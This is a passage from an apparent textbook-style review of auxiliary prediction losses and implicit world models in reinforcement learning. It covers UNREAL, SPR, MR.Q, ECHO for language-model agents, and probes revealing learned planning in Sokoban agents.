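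$$z = f_\omega(x), \qquad L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega} = \left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{RL}}}{\partial z} + \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial z}\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega}$$

λ sets the weight of the prediction loss. The encoder's gradient sums contributions from both heads, so an error in either head changes the features that the policy uses.

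The extra gradient matters most when rewards are rare. Suppose the agent in the five-state environment sees a picture of each state, and its network initially gives every action a value of zero. As with the Q-table, the first move from S to L produces no temporal-difference error, so the encoder learns nothing from it. A head trained to predict the next picture makes an error on that move, and the error changes the encoder before the agent has learned anything about rewards.

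After training, the agent needs only the encoder and the policy head to act, so an engineer can delete the prediction head without changing the agent's behaviour. The encoder keeps the weights that the prediction loss helped to train.

A low prediction loss shows that the features contain information about the future, but not that the policy uses it. The policy head may give no weight to features that only help the prediction. A large prediction head can also compute much of the prediction itself, in which case the encoder only has to preserve the information the head needs.

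### UNREAL

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an early success of this approach in visually rich environments. UNREAL adds three auxiliary tasks to A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value baseline that runs many copies of the agent in parallel.

In *pixel control*, the agent learns how to change what is on its screen. Training divides the central part of the image into a grid of 400 cells, each 4 pixels by 4, and gives a pretend reward for each cell equal to the average change in its pixels since the last frame. The network learns a Q-function for each cell by Q-learning. This is close to learning successor features with pixel changes as the features, except that each cell's Q-function is for the policy that would change that cell the most, rather than the policy the agent follows.

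In *reward prediction*, the network sees three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games, so training picks the examples so that half of them lead to a reward. Such a skewed sample would bias a value function. Here it can't bias the agent's values directly, because nothing in the agent reads the reward predictor's output. The third task, *value function replay*, trains the ordinary value function again on stored experience. The combined loss is

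$$L_{\text{UNREAL}} = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}$$

where the subscripts stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction, and c runs over the cells.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game world, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, against 54% for A3C alone. It matched A3C's best performance with about a tenth of the experience. Across 57 Atari games, its mean score was 880% of the human level and its median was 250%, so a few very high scores account for much of the mean. These figures average each agent's best three runs from a search over many settings, so a typical run would score lower. But UNREAL was less sensitive to the settings than A3C.

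Jaderberg and colleagues also tried other auxiliary losses on three maze levels. Pixel control did best, followed by predicting how the pixels would change on the next frame, then reconstructing the input image. Reconstruction sped up early learning, but the agent ended with a lower score than plain A3C. They suggest that the loss put too much weight on parts of the image that had nothing to do with reward, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

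UNREAL's auxiliary tasks train it to predict real and artificial rewards, but never the state that follows an action. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that learning a model of the environment as an auxiliary task worked in visually rich settings.

### Predicting one's own future features

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, did train a transition predictor as an auxiliary task. They started from Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and added a loss that makes the network predict its own features several steps ahead. Their method, SPR, takes a short sequence of past states and actions from the replay buffer. The encoder turns the first state into features. A small convolutional network h, the transition head, takes the features and an action and outputs a prediction of the next features.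 Training applies h again to its own output, with the next action, up to K = 5 steps:

$$\hat z_t = f(s_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+k+1} = h(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

The targets come from a second encoder, the *target encoder*, which processes the states that the agent actually reached. Gradient descent doesn't change the target encoder. Instead, its weights θ_m move a fraction of the way towards the main encoder's weights θ after each update:

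$$\theta_m \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_m + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.99, the target encoder moves 1% of the way toward the main encoder at each update. Schwarzer and colleagues used that value when they trained on unaltered images. When they used data augmentation, shifting the images slightly and varying their colours at random, τ = 0 worked best. The target encoder is then always an up-to-date copy of the main encoder, but no gradient flows through it.

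Both the predictions and the targets pass through further small layers, which give vectors ŷ and ỹ. The loss rewards vectors that point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

$$L_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat y_{t+k}^{\top}\,\tilde y_{t+k}}{\lVert \hat y_{t+k} \rVert\,\lVert \tilde y_{t+k} \rVert}$$

The total loss is Rainbow's Q-learning loss plus twice this one.

Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, just under two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. SPR with augmentation reached a median score of 0.415, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1. The best earlier method reached 0.268. To isolate the effect of the prediction loss, Schwarzer and colleagues also ran Rainbow with the same augmentation but without that loss. The table gives results for that control and for several altered versions of SPR.

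| Version, all with augmentation | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without the prediction loss | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| SPR, predicting five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| SPR, predicting one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| SPR, matching two views of the same state, no future | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| SPR without the further small layers | 0.437 | 0.171 |
| SPR with squared distance in place of direction | 0.047 | 0.040 |

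Compared with this control, the full loss raised the mean by 47% and the median by 20%. One-step prediction raised the mean but lowered the median. Schwarzer and colleagues caution that a few games determine the median, so the small differences in that column mean little. But the last row clearly shows that a seemingly minor change to the prediction loss left the agent playing only slightly better than at random, far worse than with no prediction loss.

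SPR is hard to classify as model-free or model-based. Its transition head predicts the effect of an action, and training rolls it forward five steps, so it counts as an explicit model. Under the strict definition, a model-free algorithm neither estimates nor queries such a model, so SPR is not model-free. But researchers usually call agents like this model-free, because the Q-learning targets use only real transitions and the agent picks actions from its Q-values without running the transition head. Schwarzer and colleagues describe their agent as a strong model-free one with a dynamics model added, and propose planning with that model as future work. An engineer could do this with the same trained weights, so whether the trained agent uses a model would depend on a choice made after training.

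### Why the features do not all become the same

Useless features can minimize the SPR loss. If the encoder gave every state the same features, the transition head could predict them perfectly by always outputting those features. Value learning doesn't have this problem, because real rewards enter the targets.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explained why this need not happen. They studied a simplified version with a fixed policy, a finite list of states and no actions. Each state has k features, the rows of a matrix Φ. A k × k matrix P̂ predicts the next state's features from the current ones. For a state x and the state y that follows it, both written as lists with a single 1, the prediction error is

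$$e = \hat P^{\top}\Phi^{\top}x - \Phi^{\top}y$$

During training, the predictor P̂ is always the best possible one for the current features. This approximates a small predictor learning much faster than a large encoder. The gradient for Φ treats the target Φᵀy as fixed (a *stop-gradient*).

The proof takes two lines. Because P̂ is the best linear predictor, its errors have no remaining linear relation to the features, so the average of Φᵀx eᵀ is zero. The features change at a rate of

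$$\dot\Phi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[x\,e^{\top}\right]\hat P^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Phi^{\top}\dot\Phi = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi^{\top}x\,e^{\top}\right]\hat P^{\top} = 0$$

up to a constant factor. So ΦᵀΦ, which records the length of each feature column and the angles between columns, never changes. The columns can rotate together, but they cannot shrink to zero, and two columns that start out different cannot become the same. On 100 randomly generated environments, features collapsed towards each other when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the best predictor.

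Their theory also describes what the features learn. If the transition matrix P of the policy is symmetric (going from i to j is as likely as going from j to i), the features start out orthogonal with length 1 and training samples the states uniformly, then learning never decreases

$$\operatorname{Trace}\left[(\Phi^{\top}P\,\Phi)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}P\,\Phi)\right]$$

The k leading eigenvectors of P maximise this quantity. An eigenvector of P assigns one number to each state. Replacing each state's number with its average over next states, weighted by P, multiplies every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors are those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

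A small example shows what this selects. Two rooms have two cells each, one on the left and one on the right. On each move, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.45, goes to the other cell in its room with probability 0.45, and goes to the matching cell in the other room with probability 0.1. The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern over (room 1 left, room 1 right, room 2 left, room 2 right) | Eigenvalue | What it distinguishes |
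|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.8 | Which room |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.1 | Left or right |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | −0.1 | Whether the left-right position matches the room |

With two features, the trace is highest when they span the first two patterns, where it equals 1² + 0.8² = 1.64. The features then encode which room the agent is in and ignore its position within the room, because the room predicts the future well and the position hardly does. If the reward depended on the position, these features would leave out information the agent needed. In this example, the constant pattern takes up one of the two features. The theorem rules out features that all become the same, but it allows one of them to be constant.

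P and the successor representation M for the same policy have the same eigenvectors, because M is a sum of powers of P. A self-predictive loss can therefore push a network towards some of the same structure as successor features, without anyone choosing the features to predict.

The theory doesn't guarantee that learning will reach eigenvectors. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example with a single feature in which learning gets stuck at a point that is not an eigenvector. The trace can also go down during learning if P isn't symmetric, as in the five-state environment, where the agent goes from S to L but never from L to S. For such cases, Tang and colleagues propose a second algorithm that learns two sets of features, one by predicting forwards and the other by predicting backwards.

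SPR also falls outside these conditions, because it uses deep networks and actions, and its policy changes during training. The theory covers squared distance, but SPR with squared distance failed almost completely. SPR worked best with τ = 0, while a related method for learning image features does very badly with that setting. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the Q-learning loss explains this difference, since it also trains the encoder and discourages it from giving every state the same features.

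### MR.Q, a model-free agent trained to predict dynamics

MR.Q goes further than SPR, because prediction losses alone train its encoder. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result of Parr and colleagues that learning values directly and learning a linear model give the same answer when values are linear in the features. Fujimoto and colleagues add a bound on how wrong that answer can be:

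$$\left|Q(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\left(\epsilon_r + w_{\max}\,\epsilon_p\right)$$

Here ε_r is the error in the predicted reward, ε_p is the total error in the predicted next features, and w_max is the largest value weight. With a discount of 0.99, reward predictions that are off by 0.01 can make values wrong by 1, even if the predicted features are perfect. Features that make rewards and next features easy to predict should therefore make values easy to learn. This suggests training the features to predict well and then learning the values from them.

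MR.Q does this in two parts. The encoder f turns a state into features z_s, and a second network g combines them with an action into z_sa. A single linear layer m then predicts the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode ends:

$$z_s = f(s), \qquad z_{sa} = g(z_s, a), \qquad (\tilde z_{s'},\ \tilde r,\ \tilde d) = z_{sa}^{\top}\, m$$

Training applies the predictor to its own output for five steps and adds up the errors, with a weight of 1 for the next features and 0.1 each for the reward and the end of the episode. As in SPR, the targets for the next features come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

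The other part is an ordinary model-free algorithm. A value network reads z_sa and a policy network reads z_s, and both learn from real transitions in a replay buffer, much as in TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Their gradients don't flow back into f or g, so every feature the policy reads comes from a network trained only to predict transitions, rewards and endings. MR.Q never uses its model to generate training experience or to compare action sequences before acting. The agent needs only f and the policy network to choose an action.

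Fujimoto and colleagues departed from their own theory by letting the value network be non-linear, using the next state's features as the target instead of those of the next state and action, and using the slowly changing copy of the encoder. When they undid all three changes, the average score on a set of simulated walking and running tasks fell by 1.47, from 1.46 to about the level of random play. The theory gives a reason the idea might work, but the algorithm that worked differs from the one in the theory.

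They prove a weaker result for the non-linear version. Suppose that two state-action pairs with the same features always have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of leading to each possible set of next features. Then a value function that takes only the features as input can match the true values exactly for any policy that depends only on the features, and one of those policies is optimal. This is because pairs with the same features have the same expected reward on the first step and, since they lead to the same next features with the same probabilities, on every later step.

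Fujimoto and colleagues compared MR.Q with the model-based agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 plans over a short horizon with a learned model. The researchers ran MR.Q ten times on each of the 118 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The last column gives the best model-free specialist they tested on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and scale | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | Best model-free specialist |
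|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gym walking and running tasks (TD3 = 1) | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| 28 control tasks, body measurements as input (maximum 1,000) | 835 | 530 | 783 | 566 (TD7) |
| The same 28 tasks, images as input (maximum 1,000) | 602 | 463 | 492 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| 57 Atari games (human = 1) | 2.54 | 3.74 | Not tested | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

MR.Q beat both model-based agents on the control tasks and lost to DreamerV3 on Atari, where DreamerV3 had 40 times as many parameters. DreamerV3 completely failed to learn some of the harder control tasks, including those with a simulated dog. Fujimoto and colleagues ran DreamerV3 themselves on the control tasks, using the settings its designers recommend for one of the benchmarks, so its designers might have got better results.

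The most relevant ablation removed MR.Q's prediction losses and trained the encoder through the value function instead, as an ordinary deep Q-network does. The average score fell by 0.56 on the Gym tasks, by 190 and 70 points on the two sets of 28 control tasks, and by 0.78 on Atari after a shorter training run. The prediction losses therefore account for a large part of MR.Q's performance on two of the four benchmarks. Predicting one step ahead instead of five slightly improved the Gym score but lowered the Atari score by 0.33.

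Fujimoto and colleagues write that MR.Q blurs "the boundary" between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. They conclude that the learned features may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, and that planning may be unnecessary on benchmarks like these. Their evidence supports this for the tasks they tested, but Hamrick and colleagues' results with MuZero suggest that standard control and Atari benchmarks are not where we should expect planning to matter most. Fujimoto and colleagues say that it may take more complex settings, such as Go, to show a reliable benefit from planning, and that MR.Q is not equipped for tasks that need a lot of exploration or a memory of earlier observations.

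After training, MR.Q therefore has an explicit model that predicts the next features, the reward and the end of the episode. A reader who relied on the paper's title might not look for it.

### When the extra loss adds little

An auxiliary loss can only help a network learn what the main loss hasn't already taught it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes tests in environments with a hidden state, which a recurrent network had to track from its observations. One auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the true hidden state, which no agent would have access to in practice. This loss barely helped in the simpler environments, because proximal policy optimisation had already taught the network to track the state. It did help in more complex environments and with a weaker learning algorithm.

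Another experiment shows how easily a designer could give an auxiliary loss too much credit. At every step, the agent received an extra symbol that revealed a little about the hidden state, and an auxiliary loss trained the network to predict that symbol. Reward reached 0.93 in a task where the basic algorithm had struggled. When the experimenters kept the symbol and removed the loss, reward still reached 0.90, so the extra information in the observations accounted for most of the gain. The loss did raise the score of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the hidden state from the network's activations, from 0.38 to 0.47. It also raised average reward under unfamiliar conditions from 0.61 to 0.80, although that figure came from five runs that varied a good deal.

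### Language models learn to predict before they learn to act

Before any reinforcement learning, an agent that runs on a language model has usually gone through a long pretraining stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. This can teach it both a policy and a model of what actions lead to, as in Zhu's example. The reinforcement learning that follows usually uses a policy-gradient method such as proximal policy optimisation.

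Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method for language models that doesn't learn a value function. The model attempts each task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.125, and each success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The algorithm then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

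GRPO is a model-free algorithm because it neither estimates nor queries a model of the environment. The label describes only this stage of training, and the network may have learned to predict its environment earlier. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, before training it themselves. Given a situation and an action, the model correctly described the result in 46% of 1,200 cases, as judged by another language model. In ScienceWorld, a text game with scientific tasks, it was right in 37%. A model-free algorithm that started from this network would be training one that could already predict many of the consequences of its actions.

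### Adding observation prediction to agent training

A language model that works in a computer's terminal types a command, reads the output and types another. Policy-gradient training computes its loss on the model's own tokens only. The model reads the terminal's output, but that output adds no training target. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained models on the output as well. Their loss is

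$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t \in \text{terminal output}} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where p_θ is the probability that the model gave to each token of output that actually appeared, and Z is the length of the observations. No separate head is needed, because the layer that produces the model's own words also produces these probabilities. The method costs little extra computation, and unlike GRPO alone it can learn from a task that every attempt failed. In their training of an 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded.

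Shrivastava and colleagues trained three starting models using GRPO, with and without the extra loss, and kept the other settings the same. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
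| Qwen3-8B | Held-out tasks | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| The same, after training on expert demonstrations | Held-out tasks | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| The same, after training on expert demonstrations | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Held-out tasks | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

The gains on the held-out tasks are consistent. On TerminalBench-2.0, the success rate roughly doubled from a low base for two of the three starting models. The benchmark has 89 tasks with five attempts each, and the 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23. For the model that had learned from expert demonstrations, the extra loss added one success, and with three tries per task the model did slightly worse than with GRPO alone.

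Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the terminal's responses in 2,168 attempts by a different, larger model. With the extra loss, the 14-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those it had trained on, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on less similar ones, where 0 is perfect. GRPO alone, the model-free stage, raised the success rate a great deal but barely changed the error left by earlier training. Most of the improvement in behaviour therefore came from something other than better prediction of terminal output.

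Values of the weight λ from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, agents in some runs began producing easily predicted output and no longer solved the tasks.

Some text is also a poor prediction target. Shrivastava and colleagues left out the standard warnings about badly formatted commands because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps. Other text is unpredictable, such as a random file name printed by a terminal, but the ordinary loss keeps pushing the model to predict it. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) proposes replacing −log p with 1 − p. For a token with a probability of 1%, this makes the push on the token's score a hundred times smaller. The method also drops tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. *Model What Matters* (2026) describes a method that uses the agent's later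 responses to choose which observations are worth predicting. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) replaces the next observation with targets built from the model's own statements of what it understands and what it is unsure about. It reports better results than next-observation prediction across several environments, though only for Qwen models.

These methods use prediction only as a training loss. In others, a predictor affects the agent's choices or its learning signal. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares several of these. In one, a separate model predicts the result of each candidate action while the agent is running, another model scores the results, and the agent takes the action with the best score. In another, WM-PPO, a separate model makes these predictions during training, and their scores enter the policy's update. The finished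 WM-PPO agent consists of the policy alone, as an ECHO agent does. Proximal policy optimisation is usually model-free, but here its update uses a model's predictions, so the algorithm's name would give the wrong idea of how the agent learned.

### Whether the predictions need to be right

Che and colleagues tested whether better predictions explain why an agent improves after learning to predict its observations. Their main method uses GRPO to reward a language-model agent when its prediction of the next observation resembles the real one, and gives no reward for completing tasks. They also ran two controls with the same training procedure but different rewards. In one, they scored each prediction against a real observation from a different moment in the training data. In the other, a coin flip decided the reward.

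The table gives results on ALFWorld. The first two success rates are for agents that received a list of permitted actions at each step, and the other two are for agents that had to write a valid action themselves. "In 64" is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | Correct predictions (%) | With list: single attempt | With list: in 64 | No list: single attempt | No list: in 64 |
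|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Wrong observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

With the list, the agent that learned from wrong observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. True observations gave a small advantage on a single attempt, but the advantage over wrong observations was gone by eight attempts. Without the list, the agent that learned from true observations did worst of the three trained agents. It also solved the fewest tasks in ScienceWorld, although it predicted 72% of outcomes correctly. Its success rate in 64 attempts was 11.5%, against 14.5% for wrong observations and 16% for the coin flip.

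The coin-flip reward carried no information, so the gains in that condition must have come from the training process itself. Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents were more likely to weigh up alternative actions and change their minds while reasoning, and that they got stuck in loops less often. With the list, the share of steps on which no action was carried out fell from 63% to between 14% and 38%. The pattern was similar with a different training method, in which the model learned from a teacher that could see the next observation. The single-attempt success rate was 29.3% when the teacher saw true observations and 26.7% when it saw wrong ones.

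These tests used one fairly small model and covered methods that train on prediction without a task reward. ECHO adds its prediction loss to training on task success. Its comparison with GRPO alone shows that the extra loss helped, but not that the benefit depended on using the correct terminal output. A control with mismatched output, like the one Che and colleagues used, would separate what the model learned about terminals from the general effects of more training.

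## Models and plans learned from reward alone

A network can also learn about its environment's dynamics when its only training signal is reward. Researchers have looked for this mostly in recurrent networks trained by policy-gradient methods with a learned value baseline. These networks carry a memory from one step to the next and learn to predict their total future reward, but no loss trains them to predict observations, and they have no built-in planning module.

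### Choices that look model-based

Psychologists use the *two-step task* to distinguish model-based from model-free choices. Each trial starts with a choice between two actions, A and B. Suppose A leads to state U on 80% of trials and to state V on the rest, and B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap without warning.

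Trials with an unlikely transition are the informative ones. Suppose a player chooses A, which rarely leads to V, but lands in V and gets a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while a learner that uses the transition probabilities will choose B, because V now looks like the better state and B usually leads there.

| Last trial | Learner that repeats rewarded actions | Learner that uses the transition probabilities |
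|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeats the action | Repeats the action |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual transition, reward | Repeats the action | Switches |
| Unusual transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats the action |

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM with 48 units, on a task of this kind. They used advantage actor-critic, a model-free policy-gradient algorithm. At each step, the network received the current state, its previous action and the reward that followed. Each episode had ten trials and began with a blank memory. After training, the researchers froze the weights, so the network could adapt to a new episode only through its activations. Its choices followed the right-hand column of the table, although a policy-gradient update on its own makes rewarded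 actions more likely, as in the middle column.

The same paper shows more directly that the frozen network was learning. In each episode of another experiment, the network chose 100 times between two slot machines with new payout rates. Averaged over the five best of 100 training settings, it did better than two standard algorithms but not as well as the optimal one. When Wang and colleagues removed the previous reward from its input, it did no better than chance.

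In 2018, Wang and others proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists model-based behaviour on the two-step task among the findings their account explains.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice pattern has other interpretations. If the transition probabilities never change, a fixed rule produces the whole right-hand column: choose B after a reward in V or no reward in U, and otherwise choose A. Training would select this rule because B usually leads to V, but a network that follows it doesn't predict where either action leads when it chooses. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan raised a similar problem for animal experiments in 2015. Swapping the usual destinations of A and B would test for the fixed rule, because a network following it would then choose the wrong action most of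 the time.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, looked inside a network for a larger part of the environment's dynamics, namely where an agent can and can't move. They trained agents controlled by an ordinary LSTM to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. An agent received the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point, but it couldn't see or feel anything. On each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees, or stop. It received reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

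In houses that were not part of its training, the blind agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal on 95.1% of attempts. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, managed 94.0%. The blind agent took longer routes. It scored 62.9 on a measure that combines success with path length, where 100 means always taking the shortest route, and the agent with the camera scored 83.0. A hand-written program that walks straight towards the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46, even when an oracle told it which way to turn at each wall.

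The agent needed its memory to reach the goal. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the network to its current observation, it almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. A linear probe on the network's activations detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent had hit something on its last move. Ten of the 3,072 activations were enough for 96%. The agent had no touch sensor, so it must have worked out the collisions from how far it actually moved.

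Wijmans and colleagues also took the memory of an agent that had finished a route and gave it to a second blind agent at the original starting point. The second agent did far better than it would have without the transplant, and it usually skipped the dead ends and detours the first agent had taken. They could also decode floor plans showing where the free space was from the same memories.

A map of free space shows which moves will succeed, so it captures part of the transition function. The agent's memory therefore held an implicit model of the house. This model had lost the detours and kept mainly what mattered for reaching the goal.

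The training environments mattered as much as the algorithm. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there. It succeeded on 100% of attempts in that house and on none in new houses.

### A foraging agent that needed a prediction loss

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimisation to train agents with a recurrent network of 512 units in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 × 96 squares. An agent there has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators while seeing only the 9 × 11 squares around it. The reward was 0.5 per step when health, food, water and energy were all above half their maximum, and it fell by 0.2 for each one below half.

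The agents explored a new arena in widening loops and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had eaten less and met fewer predators. A linear decoder could use an agent's activations to recover its position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps in the past and 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour without an explicit world model.

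However, these agents didn't learn from reward alone, because an auxiliary loss also trained the network to output the agent's current position. When the researchers removed this loss, the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones, and the decoder did no better than chance. Positions could therefore be decoded from the network only because of this loss. The blind agents in the houses had no such loss, but they received their position as an input on every step, whereas the foragers had to keep track of it themselves. This may explain the difference.

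Being able to decode an agent's future position isn't evidence of a plan. If an agent always walks the same loop, its position 50 steps from now is easy to predict, even though it has never evaluated another route.

### Solving Sokoban without a search procedure

The strongest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner loses the level. Whether a move is good therefore depends on what will happen many moves later.

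In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used a model-free actor-critic method to train a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose memory has the same grid layout as the board, with a list of numbers for each square. It updates each square from its neighbours by convolution. The DRC(3,3) version stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*.

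The researchers compared DRC with other networks on test levels of the easiest kind, after 20 million and after a billion steps of experience. The other networks included I2A, which rolls a model of the environment forward and passes the results to its policy, and ATreeC, which has a search tree built into its layers.

| Network | Planning structure built in | Levels solved after 20 million steps (%) | After a billion steps (%) |
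|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | No | 14 | 96 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | No | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Yes | 21 | 84 |
| DRC with a flat memory instead of a grid | No | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Yes | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | Yes | 12 | 56 |

The original I2A paper reported 90%, with somewhat different training. The value iteration network's repeated convolution suits mazes better than box-pushing. On 32 × 32 mazes, the network solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC, but DRC was slightly ahead after ten million.

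These scores can't show which networks plan. The ordinary convolutional network with no memory solved 92% of the levels, and the three networks with built-in planning structure were among the four worst. Guez and colleagues therefore proposed three behavioural signs of planning: the agent copes with new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more time to compute.

DRC met all three criteria. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. A smaller version of the network lost 18.5 points, and the I2A paper had reported a loss of 34. When training used only 10,000 different levels, the gap between results on training levels and new levels was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for the smaller version. To test the use of extra time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start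 of a level, so the network processed the same picture several more times. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while the flat-memory LSTM did not improve.

The last test is the most informative, because a network that reacted to the board in a fixed way would gain nothing from seeing the same board again. But a recurrent network could use the extra ticks to refine something other than a plan, such as its estimate of which move is best. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so their experiments don't show what the network computes during the extra ticks.

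### Reading a plan out of the network

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on 250 million moves of Sokoban, then looked inside it. They tested separately for each of their three conditions for planning: forming plans, predicting their consequences, and acting on them.

First they guessed what a plan would look like in this game. Each move changes only squares next to the agent, so a natural plan would consist of a note attached to each square. They proposed two kinds of note, which they call concepts:

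- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign the labels only after the agent had finished the level.

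They trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. The smallest kind, a 1 × 1 probe, reads only the 32 numbers stored for one square and has one weight vector for each of the five label values, 160 weights in all. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so the researchers scored the probes with macro F1, which weights the five values equally and would give a low score to a probe that always predicted "never".

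A probe might work out the agent's future moves by itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. To check, Bush and colleagues trained the same type of probe on the raw picture of the board, and these probes did much worse than those trained on the network's memory. Giving a probe the 3 × 3 patch around a square helped the picture probes a good deal but barely helped the memory probes. The network therefore stores the information about a square at the matching place in its memory.

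When the researchers drew the decoded values as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at the same time. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which looks for a path from both ends until the two halves meet. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

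They also repeated the waiting experiment with the probes, holding the agent still for five steps to give it 15 extra ticks. On average over 1,000 episodes, the decoded arrows came closer to what the agent eventually did as the ticks went on. During the first 50 million moves of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time at about the point when its arrows became accurate.

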